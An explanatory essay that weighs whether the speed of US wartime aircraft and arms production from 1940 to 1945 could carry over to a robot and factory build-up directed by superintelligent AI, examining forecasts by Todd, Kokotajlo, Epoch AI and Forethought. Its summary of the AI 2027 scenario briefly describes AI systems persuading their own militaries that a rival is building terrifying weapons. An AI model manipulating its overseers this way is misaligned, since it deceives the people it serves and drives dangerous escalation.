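# Would wartime industrial speed carry over to an expansion directed by AI?

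## The wartime production record and the question it is used to answer

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States expanded its output of aircraft, ships, tanks and synthetic rubber at rates it has rarely matched. Some people who forecast the effects of advanced AI use that record to estimate how fast robots, chip plants and power stations could be built if AI systems planned and directed the work. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Todd (2025) pointed to the car companies that switched to tanks and aircraft, and roughly estimated that converted car factories could produce a billion robots a year in under five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that the war "seems like the right comparison" for a world in which humans still run everything. Sceptics answer that American industry in 1940 had idle workers and machines, proven designs, short supply chains and a government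 that could command materials, and that an AI-directed expansion might have none of these.

### From rearmament to the peak of November 1943

In January 1940 American factories, and a few in Canada that the US financed, delivered 255 military aircraft. Only 28 were fighters, by the Army Air Forces' count in *Aircraft and Equipment*. Laws hindered a large increase. According to Jaworski and Fishback's *World War II* (2014), Congress had passed four neutrality acts since 1935 and had restricted cost-reimbursement contracts, which many people associated with war profiteering. Attitudes softened after the events in Europe of April to June 1940. On 26 May President Franklin Roosevelt set out a rearmament programme in a radio address, and two days later a National Defense Advisory Commission began coordinating industrial production.

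Congress then removed the obstacles over a few months. In June and July it let the government negotiate contracts that covered a firm's costs plus a fixed fee, in place of competitive bidding. It passed a draft law in September and, in October, a tax act that let firms write off new war plants faster. Even so, the federal government paid for over three-quarters of the new facilities and equipment of the war years. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body, spent about $7 billion on factories and machinery that the government owned and private contractors ran. The coordinating agency changed its name and powers twice and became the War Production Board in January 1942. War spending rose from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $93.4 billion in 1944. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) puts government purchases at 9% of GDP at the start of the war and 44% in 1945.

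Most of this production came after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that, contrary to common belief, the economy was not close to fully mobilized at that point. Barely 5% of real US defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by then. Factories had finished only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build in those years, and these were not the largest. The armed forces had grown from 330,000 people in 1939 to 1.6 million, but would later peak at over 12 million.

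Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943. Employment in the aircraft plants peaked in the same month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) counted about 59,000 workers in January 1940, 936,000 in November 1943 and 769,000 in August 1944.

The climb from Roosevelt's May 1940 address to the peak took about three and a half years, and the first year and a half yielded few aircraft. The expansion looks much faster when measured from Pearl Harbor, because that starting date leaves out the months when Britain, France and the US government were already placing orders and paying for plants.

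The Army Air Forces count gives the growth year by year. The *annual production multiplier* is a year's output divided by the previous year's, so 2 means output doubled.

| Year | All military aircraft | Multiplier | Fighters | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 1,689 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 4,421 | 2.6 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 10,780 | 2.4 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 24,005 | 2.2 |
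| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 38,895 | 1.6 |

The totals count small trainers and four-engined bombers alike, so they understate the later growth. Trainers made up 45% of deliveries in 1940 and 8% in 1944. Oversupply also contributed to the slowdown of 1944. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, by that spring factories were building more aircraft than the forces could use, and the government began to cut production. But growth in fighter production had been slowing since 1941, well before there was a surplus of them.

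### Build time and throughput

Discussions of wartime speed often confuse two quantities. *Build time* is the time from the decision to build a plant or machine until it works as intended. *Throughput* is the number of units produced per year.

Suppose a plant takes 12 months to build and then makes 100 machines a year. A country that starts one plant gets 100 machines in the second year. If it starts ten plants on the same day, it gets 1,000. If it also finds the workers to run each plant on two shifts, it may get close to 2,000. That would raise throughput almost twentyfold, even though every plant still took 12 months to build. If the country instead learns to build a plant in six months but starts only one, the first machines arrive half a year sooner, but the plant still makes only 100 a year.

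A rise in aircraft output could therefore come from more plants started at once, more workers and longer hours in each, better methods, or quicker construction. Annual totals cannot separate these causes, but the Army Air Forces figures for single plants help a little. Ford's Willow Run factory in Michigan delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The slow start belongs to build time as defined above, because a bomber plant that delivers 24 aircraft in a year does not yet work as intended. But output tripled from 1943 to 1944, when the factory was already in production. Grumman's site at Bethpage, New York, went from 148 aircraft in 1940 to 6,328 in 1944. About half of all aircraft delivered in 1944, summed from the plant-by-plant figures, came from sites that had already delivered at least one in 1940. Some firms enlarged those sites in the meantime, so there was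 construction there too, but it extended plants that were already operating.

Hiring accounted for much of the remaining increase. Between January 1940 and November 1943, the workforce in the aircraft plants grew about 16-fold, while monthly deliveries grew about 34-fold. If output per worker had stayed flat, the new workers would have raised production to nearly half the 1943 level.

Ilzetzki digitized the monthly reports that aircraft factories sent to the military, which cover 61 plants and 83 models. The military gave more orders to the plants it expected to do well, so simply comparing orders with productivity would mislead. Ilzetzki instead used swings in national demand for a broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers, on the grounds that these followed strategy and had little to do with any one plant's efficiency. In the average plant, each extra 1% of demand raised total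 factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) by about a third of a percent. In the published version of the paper, Ilzetzki (2024) traces the gains to better production methods, outsourcing and a campaign against absenteeism, none of which needs a new building. The result is for aircraft only, and Field finds that productivity in US manufacturing as a whole fell over the war.

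Some wartime plants went up very fast. TIME's *Arms for the Ships* reported that the 15 buildings of a naval ordnance plant outside Detroit were completed in seven months, though that does not include the time needed to start production. Some modern factories have been built at a similar speed. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, notes that Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial car production in eight months. It estimates that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and two years or more in the West. A couple of examples cannot settle how wartime construction compares with today's, but they suggest that much of what was unusual about the war was the number of plants and workers the country committed at the same time. By the end of 1943, 81 airframe, engine and propeller plants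 were running.

Build time matters most at the beginning of an expansion. However many factories a country starts at once, none adds to output until it is finished, so Denain and Rivière expect robot production to stay near its existing trend until the first new plants open.

### Epoch AI's table of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. One of their methods is to compare a product's annual production multiplier before and after past *demand shocks*, meaning sudden large rises in demand. The table gives their six cases. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show the second multiplier divided by the first and the time output takes to double at the faster rate.

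| Case | Before | After | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
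| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from these that demand shocks speed up growth by about 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". Soviet tanks are at the bottom of the range and American fighters at the top, with American tanks and artillery shells in between. Rubber is above the range and drones are below it. Rubber is easy to set apart because the industry started from almost nothing, so any real output appears as very fast growth. Even so, the industry took four years to build with government money and wartime urgency behind it. Drones are harder to set apart, because the report's summary gives them as an example of the 1.4 to 2.2 range, while its table puts them at 1.2.

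To apply the range to a robot, take the product's present growth, multiply, and convert back into a doubling time. Quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that firms buy for inspection and security, have been doubling in output every 10 months. That is an annual multiplier of 2^(12/10), or about 2.3. Multiplying by 1.4 gives 3.2, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 5.1. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(multiplier), which comes to about 7 months for the lower figure and 5 for the higher. (Denain and Rivière print 5 to 8.)

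The fighter figure of 2.8, which sets the top of the range, looks high. In the Army Air Forces count, no single year reaches 2.8, and the average from 1940 to 1944 is 2.2. A starting year before 1940 may account for the difference. Using 2.2 lowers the acceleration for fighters to about 1.75 and makes the fastest doubling time for quadrupeds 6 months, so the difference has little effect on the result.

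It matters more whether one carries over the wartime growth multiplier itself or, as here, its ratio to the prewar multiplier. American fighter output went from slow growth to multiplying by 2.8 a year. Quadruped output already multiplies by 2.3 a year, and applying the ratio raises that to 5.1, faster than any product in the table ever grew, including rubber. A young, fast-growing industry may be able to add a wartime surge on top of its existing growth. But the early growth and the surge may also draw on the same easy gains, in which case multiplying them counts those gains twice. The six cases give some reason to worry about this, because the only product growing faster than quadrupeds before its shock was the American tank, and its ratio was 1.7.

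The remaining doubt is how long such rates last. Denain and Rivière write that producers can sustain them for years while demand lasts. Fighter production did keep growing for years, but by a smaller multiple each year.

The effect of these choices is clearest for humanoid robots. World output in 2025 was about 16,000 and was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière consider that rate anomalous because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. They assume that growth slows to a doubling about every nine months by the end of 2027, when production would be about 200,000 a year, and that a demand shock then arrives. Three years of accelerated growth bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. Their separate analysis of factories and component supply gives lower figures, with 5 to 10 million plausible. To get from 200,000 to Todd's billion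 a year in five years, output would have to multiply by about 5.5 every year, the very top of the accelerated range. Todd's estimate starts from the capacity of car factories, not from existing robot output. Still, no product in the table grew 5.5-fold a year after its shock, which weakens the war as support for the billion.

### Three claims to keep apart

*The same speed is possible.* One good case is nearly enough to support this claim, and the war provides several. American factories more than doubled their fighter output three years running, so a large industrial economy can expand production of a complicated machine that quickly. Denain and Rivière reach the same modest conclusion, that growth of this size is physically achievable. The fact that this speed has been reached before is little evidence of how hard it would be to reach again with a different product.

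To say that the same speed is likely, one needs to know how often a surge in demand leads to growth like this, and under what conditions. Denain and Rivière's six cases cannot show how often, because they picked cases in which production had to ramp up under pressure. They say it is unclear whether the cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robots, since demand for a machine that replaces manual workers could be far larger than demand for tanks, but wartime governments could redirect whole industries by order. The slower growth in the recent cases is a reason for caution. After the surge in demand, output grew by between 1.9 and 4.65 times a year in the four cases from the Second World War, and by 1.3 and 1.7 in the two from the Ukraine war. A smaller shock explains some of that gap, and the loss of whatever made the 1940s special might explain some too.

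No wartime case can directly support the claim that AI would be faster, since people ran all of them. The Epoch estimates cannot either, because Denain and Rivière assume throughout that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers are in charge. They leave aside superintelligent direction of the scale-up and, for the most part, robots that help to build more robots. Kokotajlo's remark about the war has the same limit, because he offered it for a "human-only world". To predict a pace faster than the wartime one, or even to treat the wartime pace as a floor, a forecaster also has to argue that production delays in the 1940s came largely from planning, design and coordination, that AI systems would shorten those delays, and that the expansion would not lose more from the absence of wartime conditions than it gained.

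## The case that AI direction could match or beat the wartime pace

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the fullest attempt at that argument. In April 2025, three months after he compared a robot build-up to the war, he and his colleagues published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a scenario, with dates, of how advanced AI might arrive and what might follow. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by December, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year when they wrote the scenario, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

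In the version of the story where the US and China race each other, the industrial build-up comes in 2028. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive regulation and an AI system acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them through each detail of building the factories. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity. By the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence and perhaps half a year after the zones open, the zones produce a million robots a month.

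Kokotajlo and colleagues model an AI-directed expansion on the Second World War, when car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks and governments redirected materials and transport. They imagine a similar conversion, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". The AI first refits existing factories to mass-produce robots it has designed. Those robots help build new factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own materials and energy. They estimate that the robot economy would double in size about once a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could still buy from the human economy.

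One reason given for expecting a doubling time of a year is that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison makes reproduction look easier than it is, because making a factory's weight in cars is not the same as making another factory, and because it leaves out the steelworks, toolmakers and parts suppliers that the factory depends on.

### Why better planners might beat the 1940s

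Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, sets out the reasoning most plainly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His main example is Ford's Willow Run plant, which he says was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for a bomber factory. The plant's 1944 total averages one every 2.2 hours around the clock, so the hourly figure must describe working hours or the best months. He credits the speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented people in charge, and a company that already knew how to build and staff factories.

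A superintelligence would supply the talent itself, but it would still need money, government support and factories. Alexander expects investors to provide the money, since few would turn down a stake in a superintelligence. Governments would help to avoid falling behind their rivals. If full automation meant growth of 50% a year and a half-hearted version meant 25%, a country with China close behind could not safely delay for long. Alexander also notes that OpenAI was worth more in 2025 than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, and could buy Ford for its factories.

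The last step is that if officials in the 1940s needed three years, a superintelligence might need one year. Alexander is sceptical of this step but admits he has only vague heuristics to set against the other forecasters' work. The earlier steps make it plausible that an AI could have what Ford had, which would support a pace like the wartime one, but they don't support the one-year figure.

In the comments on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, Todd's post on the LessWrong forum, Kokotajlo argues that better direction could speed up expansion because companies facing the same physical bottlenecks already move at very different speeds. This is a reply to the usual objection that such bottlenecks would hold back even a brilliant planner. He says SpaceX seems to go about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, and a superintelligence should be at least as far above Elon Musk as Musk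 is above a typical competitor.

This is a good kind of evidence, because both companies deal with the same physics and much the same regulators. But it is a single pair, and Kokotajlo chose it knowing which company was ahead. The two may also differ in money, customers and tolerance for failed rockets. And a fivefold gap between a slow company and a fast one does not show that the fast one could become five times faster still. Musk's companies may already have removed most of the delays that good management can remove.

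The planner in the zones also has to do more than run a company well. A reader commenting on *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast page from the AI research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two functions of prices. Prices help to compute how an economy should use its resources, which a superintelligence might do well without them. They also reveal information that people hold privately, such as the wage at which someone would agree to dig trenches, and an outside planner may have no other way to learn it. This objection to planning without prices is weaker for a build-up that mostly makes robots and factories, because the planner does not need to know what consumers want. It still needs workers and suppliers to agree to terms. In *AI 2027*, the zones get that agreement through the market, attracting workers with pay.

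### The incentive to build robots

The wartime government bought aircraft at almost any price. For robots, the motive would be profit, and Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates how large it could be. A humanoid robot cost about $100,000 when about 10,000 were made a year. In solar energy, costs fell about 20% with each doubling of production. If robots follow the same pattern, a thousandfold rise in output, which is ten doublings, would bring the price down to about $10,000, or 40 cents an hour over three years of round-the-clock work. Maintenance would roughly double the hourly cost, and electricity would add about 3 cents. Todd concludes that a robot would eventually cost under $1 an hour, 10 to 100 times less than a worker in a rich country, and that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

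The $10,000 price applies only after the scale-up. The same arithmetic for a $100,000 robot gives about $4 an hour for the hardware and another $4 for maintenance. Todd estimates that running the AI will cost up to $10 an hour at first, falling about threefold a year. So the first useful robots might cost around $18 an hour, not far below an American labourer's wage, and under $10 two years later. Companies would still have good reason to buy them, but the extreme profits would come late in the expansion, when they are least needed.

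Governments might not wait for the profits. Davidson and Hadshar, two researchers at Forethought, expect rival states to compete for the military technologies that cheap physical labour would make possible. The main push in *AI 2027* is also military. The AI systems on each side persuade their own armed forces that the other country is building terrifying new weapons, so the zones begin as part of an arms build-up. The scenario's wartime urgency therefore depends on assuming something close to a war.

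### Todd and Kokotajlo put numbers on it

Todd bases his estimate of a billion robots a year on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kg. If car plants were half as effective at making robots, they could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

Estimates based on floor space are much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that RoboFab, a humanoid factory run by the American company Agility, could make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, so a converted plant would make roughly as many robots as it used to make cars. Converting the whole world car industry would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. The RoboFab density is uncertain because it comes from a company target that Denain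 and Rivière cut to 60%, and a mature factory might fit in more production. Still, the gap shows how much Todd's result depends on robots being about as easy to make, per kilogram, as cars. In the forum discussion, Todd accepted that the extra processing might reduce output by another factor of two.

In the original thread, Kokotajlo guessed at two growth rates, one for a world where humans run everything and one for a world with superintelligence in charge. For the human-run world, he looked briefly at the war and thought that combat aircraft output had risen tenfold in the first year or two, then roughly doubled each year. He inferred that output of humanoid robots might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

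That needs five tenfold years in a row. The wartime pattern he described, two tenfold years followed by three doublings, would turn 10,000 robots into only 8 million. Todd replied that tenfold growth for five years "sounds like a lot" and that wartime production had not quite reached that rate. Army Air Forces figures support this. Fighter output grew about sixfold from 1940 to 1942, and deliveries of all aircraft other than trainers grew about 26-fold from 1940 to 1944, an average of 2.3-fold a year.

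Todd also doubted that a market could match the wartime effort. He had assumed early profit margins of 90% to 99%, but thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war, which could make a human-run robot expansion slower.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a superintelligence would begin by studying two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the designs of current humanoid robots. Within a week it would produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make about a million improved robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. Robot production would rise a hundredfold in that half year, compared with tenfold in a full year under human managers.

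Nearly all of the six months is physical work. Denain and Rivière put a full refit of an American car plant at 6 to 10 months under ordinary managers, and Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in 8 to 10. So Kokotajlo assumes almost no speedup in the refit itself. The gain comes from skipping the years a company takes to learn to make a new product, and from refitting enough factories at once. The main disagreement is whether an AI could skip that learning by studying other companies' data. Kokotajlo presents the claim that it could as a guess.

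He forecast that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Output would have to grow another thousandfold in the second six months, and he did not describe how. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote and which was published three months later, put production at 12 million robots a year at about the same point, roughly one-eightieth of his earlier figure. Todd agreed that superintelligence might make the expansion about five times faster than the human-run case, and gave a range of 2 to 10 times in the article. Neither derived the multiplier.

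Another comment in the thread went further and treated about five times the wartime pace as a lower bound for an expansion that superintelligence directs at every level. The upper bound would be self-assembling molecular machines. The comment does not discuss the wartime conditions that such an expansion would lack.

### Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), which its authors call a rough research note, builds its estimate from parts instead of multiplying a historical speed by a guess. They expect physical growth to pass through stages, starting with AI-directed labour, which needs no new robots. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI systems would watch the work, advise each person in real time, improve the processes of whole factories, and coordinate large projects, adjusting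 the plan as work proceeds. In a forum summary, also titled *The industrial explosion*, they say AI-directed labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

The estimate has three factors:

| Factor | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Firms well above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm |
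| More manual workers | about 2x | Office workers move into physical jobs once AI can do their old ones |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. The worker figure comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one study, the standard deviation of output, a measure of how widely workers differ, was 20% of the average. A worker three standard deviations above the average, the best in several hundred, would then produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A second study gives 1.9. For firms, Davidson and Hadshar go only two standard deviations above the average, because an AI without advanced robots could improve a firm's planning much faster than its machinery.

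The firm factor is the largest and the least certain. Economists often measure a firm's output in dollars, because they rarely have counts of identical goods. Suppose two firms have the same workforce and each makes 1,000 identical bolts a day, but one has a captive customer and charges twice as much. In the data, that firm looks twice as productive, yet if an AI ran the other firm just as well, it would make no more bolts. Differences in machinery also explain part of the gap, since newer machines let each worker produce more. Davidson and Hadshar allow for some of this by stopping at two standard deviations, but they do not separate management from the other causes of the remaining gap. If management accounts for half of a threefold gap, better management alone gives a factor of about 1.7 (1.7 × 1.7 is roughly 3).

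There is probably some double counting as well. Well-run firms tend to attract better workers, so part of their advantage may already be counted in the worker factor.

The extra workers also need machines and floor space. In a standard growth model where labour receives about 60% of income, doubling the workforce with the same equipment raises output by only about half. Extra shifts could do better in plants that now stand empty at night. Using 1.7 for management and 1.5 for the extra workers lowers the total to about 5. These values are only illustrative, but moderate doubts about two of the factors are enough to halve the estimate.

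Davidson and Hadshar make a similar cut themselves in an appendix on how fast robots could reproduce. They reduce the combined gain from better workers and better firms from 6 to between 2 and 4, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

The worker factor may be far too low. The calculation assumes that output follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. If the distribution has a fat tail, a few workers produce many times the average, and an AI that copied them would raise output much more. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar mention a study that measured performance in dollars and found that workers one standard deviation up were twice as productive as the median, and workers three up were 25 times as productive.

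Defenders of the bell curve reply that studies with objective measures of output mostly find it in ordinary jobs, and that heavily skewed results appear more clearly in elite knowledge work. Critics answer that those studies pick tasks where nobody could produce ten times the average. For factory work, this objection may favour the lower figure, because an assembly-line worker cannot work faster than the line and so faces the same kind of limit. A fat tail would matter more for welders, toolmakers and the people who install and adjust machines, provided that their advantage comes from knowledge an AI can pass on through a headset and not from manual skill.

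Even the full tenfold gain, spread over three years, would not clearly beat the wartime pace for any one product. Output would multiply by about 2.2 a year, the same as the average for American fighters from 1940 to 1944. But the fighter industry grew largely by taking workers and materials from elsewhere, while Davidson and Hadshar mean the physical output of the whole economy. Their claim is much larger than the wartime record can support, since productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war. A robot industry could also draw workers from other industries, so its output might grow by more than 2.2 times a year.

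### One year under AI planners, three under human managers

*AI 2027* describes production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière find 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, three years after the surge in demand. They call 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and say that more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

Both forecasts start at the end of 2027, when Denain and Rivière expect output of about 200,000 humanoids a year. Reaching 5 to 10 million in three years would require output to double every six to eight months, while reaching 12 million in one year would require it to double every two months. AI direction would have to make growth three to four times faster, which is within Todd's range of 2 to 10 times.

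The comparison is loose because *AI 2027* counts several kinds of robot. If robotic arms and quadrupeds are included, output at the end of 2027 would be about 1.4 million, and the target of 12 million would be less than a ninefold rise. Including robot vacuum cleaners would put the world past the target already, but the scenario is plainly about machines that can do factory and construction work. The starting number is therefore probably closer to the humanoid figure, though the required speed-up could still be much smaller than fourfold.

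Floor space would not rule out 12 million. At RoboFab's density it would take about 130 million square feet, equal to the floor space of the plants that now make 15% of the world's cars. Time is the tighter limit. If refits began the moment superintelligence arrived and took the usual 6 to 10 months, the new lines would have between two and six months to reach full output. If refits began when the zones opened in mid-2028, the lines would have almost no time. Willow Run delivered only 24 bombers in 1942, its first year of deliveries. For Kokotajlo and colleagues to be right, superintelligence would have to avoid most of that slow start in many factories at once, or refit the plants much faster than anyone does now.

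Some sceptics think even the human-run forecasts are too fast. In the Asterisk debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million to a billion cost-effective robots, noting that the robotaxi company Waymo has working software but still needs years to expand. If the growth that Denain and Rivière call plausible continued after 2030, output would pass 100 million a year about five or six years after the surge in demand. Much of the difference arises because the Asterisk participant counts from a prototype that still has to become cheap and easy to repair, while Denain and Rivière count from robots that buyers already want in huge numbers.

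## The case that wartime speed came from idle capacity and converted plants

Sceptics of the wartime comparison argue that the American economy had a lot of spare capacity in 1940. After a decade of depression, millions of people wanted work, many mills ran well below capacity, and a large car industry could switch to aircraft and tanks. If the country produced arms quickly mainly by putting idle people and machines to work, its record is weak evidence of how fast an already busy economy could expand. Sceptics also attribute the speed to proven designs, short supply chains and a government that could command materials.

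Economists call idle or underused workers, machines and buildings *slack*. If slack explains the wartime speed, there should have been plenty of it in 1940, and output should have stopped growing soon after it ran out. There was plenty in 1940, but much of it was gone by Pearl Harbor, when most of the aircraft production was still to come.

### When the slack ran out

U.S. unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1929 to 25% in 1933 and stayed in double digits for more than a decade (Field 2013, *Economic Growth and Recovery in the United States*). It was still 10.9% when Germany invaded France in May 1940 (Rockoff 2025, *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*). Unemployment was 1.5% when Japan surrendered in August 1945.

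Gordon and Krenn's *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41* estimates that the whole economy's output was 21.9% below potential in early 1939 and 1.3% above it in the last quarter of 1941. Potential output is roughly what the country could produce at full employment. Rising from 78% of potential to 100% is a 28% increase in output, which an economy can in principle achieve without new factories.

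Yet 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, according to the military history *Industrial Mobilization*. That is hard to reconcile with an economy running above its potential unless a larger share of workers than of machines was idle, which was probably the case. Field finds that private plant and equipment barely grew between 1929 and 1941, while the population did grow. By late 1941, factories may have been running near capacity even though several million people were out of work.

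Even idle capacity took time to bring back. *State of Business Bottlenecks*, a Time article from autumn 1939, reported that the steel industry would need four months to reach 85% of its supposed capacity of 72 million tons, and a full year to refit the obsolete mills and reach 100%. The most efficient producers had already sold all they could make until well into 1940, so the idle mills were mostly the old ones. Demand for tin plate brought 63 old-fashioned hand mills in Pennsylvania and Ohio back into operation.

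By March 1941, nine months before Pearl Harbor, several basic industries had reached the limit of their capacity and some materials were short, though millions of people still had no job. Time reported that federal officials were rationing aluminium and machine tools and had just put nickel, magnesium and the synthetic rubber neoprene under similar control. These controls were mild by later standards. Field finds little or no rationing before December 1941 apart from machine tools, and dates the general change from surpluses to shortages to 1942, when producers hoarded materials and production kept stopping and starting.

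The pool of unemployed workers was too small to last. After 1941 the armed forces grew by more than 10 million people, twice the number unemployed at the end of that year, while arms factories were also hiring. Employers took on more women, teenagers and older workers, many of whom had not been looking for jobs before the war.

### Government plant and the peak of production

The government was adding factories as the slack disappeared. To estimate how much it added, Field starts with existing figures for government investment in manufacturing, subtracts the plant that went out of use, and compares the remainder with privately owned plant valued at the same prices. The table shows his estimates alongside the yearly growth in aircraft output.

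| Year | Government plant, as an addition to private manufacturing capital | Annual production multiplier, all military aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8% | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 27% | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 41% | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 50% | 1.1 |

By 1944 the government owned about a third of all manufacturing capital. Aircraft output grew fastest in 1941, when there was still slack, though it also started from a low base that year. Output still multiplied by 2.5 in the year of shortages, so slack explains the start of the expansion better than its peak.

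Idle builders working in 1940 and 1941 probably put up some of the plants that opened in 1942. But most of the government's plant came after 1941, and shortages affected its construction. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) describes construction firms that could not get enough structural steel, so they held up the roofs of many one-storey federal factories with frames of kiln-dried wood.

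The United States expanded its manufacturing plant much faster during the war than it does today. Government plant alone raised manufacturing capital by more than 17% between 1941 and 1942. American manufacturing capacity grew 1.1% in 2025, and the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) projected 1.0% for 2026. Capital and capacity are different measures, but the gap in growth rates is too wide for that to matter much.

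### The car industry was busy when it switched

The car industry only partly fits the idea that wartime speed came from idle capacity. It had room to grow in the 1930s, since it made more than 4 million passenger cars in 1929 and did not match that again until 1949. But Field finds that car output rose quickly in 1940 and 1941 and was approaching the 1929 level in the first half of 1941. Government economists worried that the country could not make both cars and weapons, because steel and machine tools were already running short.

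When car production stopped, the war economy gained workers and floor space that the industry had been using. It also gained materials, since car makers had consumed 18% of the country's steel, 80% of its rubber and 34% of its lead in 1939. Economists would call this diversion. It matters for the comparison because diversion, unlike using slack, which displaces almost no other production, gives up whatever the diverted workers and plants would have made.

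Plants also lose production while they convert. Rockoff takes an example from Field's book, Ford's peacetime switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Ford had to retool its entire production line, and its output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. Production then recovered quickly, and Ford had sold a million Model As by February 1929.

Rockoff finds that real consumption fell from 1941 to 1942 but was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, though price controls and rationing make the figures uncertain. Slack is a likely reason consumption held up. An economy well below its potential can add a war industry and still feed and clothe people better than before, while one that starts at full employment has to take more from consumers or grow the new industry more slowly.

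### Productivity fell while arms output soared

If the country had mostly learned to build better, manufacturing should have become more productive during the war. Field finds that it became less so. He measures total factor productivity with a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3:

productivity growth = output growth − (0.7 × labour growth) − (0.3 × capital growth)

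He measures labour by combining the number of full-time workers with weekly hours. He measures output as the value that manufacturers added to their materials, adjusted for inflation with consumer price indexes. Between 1941 and 1948, output grew 1.98% a year, labour 1.94%, and capital, including the government's plants, 6.75%. By his formula, productivity fell about 1.4% a year, which is output growth minus the weighted contributions of labour (1.36 points) and capital (2.03 points). By the same method, productivity had risen 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941.

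Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, chose those two years because both were, in economic terms, peacetime years, which makes their outputs easier to compare. The estimates for the war years are less certain and show a steeper decline. Productivity fell by an estimated 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. That would leave it about a tenth below its 1941 level in 1944 and nearly a fifth below in 1945. The 1945 figure includes the end of the war, when the military stopped buying and factories began to switch back, so the 1944 figure is a better guide to the expansion.

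He gives three causes. Factories switched suddenly to products they had not made before. Firms adapted badly to shortages, as the hoarding and interrupted production showed. Enemy action also cut off supplies, notably natural rubber and the petroleum that refineries in the Northeast depended on.

Productivity falls whether or not one counts the government's plants, and neither version comes near the 3% yearly gains of the 1930s. Field's 2018 paper used only private capital, which grew 3.90% a year, and found a decline of just 0.55% a year. Adding the government's plants makes the decline larger. One could object to including them because many had little to do in 1948, when nobody was buying the weapons their machines were specialised to make.

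### Gordon's reply and the price of a bomber

Robert Gordon, the economist whose count of government investment Field uses, takes the opposite view, that the war was an "economic miracle" that raised productivity permanently. In his account, shipyards, aircraft plants and then the rest of manufacturing learned to produce far more with each hour of labour, and firms kept the new methods after the war. He argues that this kind of progress does not reverse because "people do not forget". Field reported in 2025 that Gordon remained sceptical of his results.

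Field accepts that the learning was real, but thinks most of it was specific to products that the country soon stopped making. He also disputes where the postwar gains came from. Productivity in the private economy outside farming rose by about 1.3% a year between 1941 and 1948, but the main contributors were wholesale and retail trade, railways and utilities, which had been short of capital during the war. Manufacturing, which received the new plants, lowered the average.

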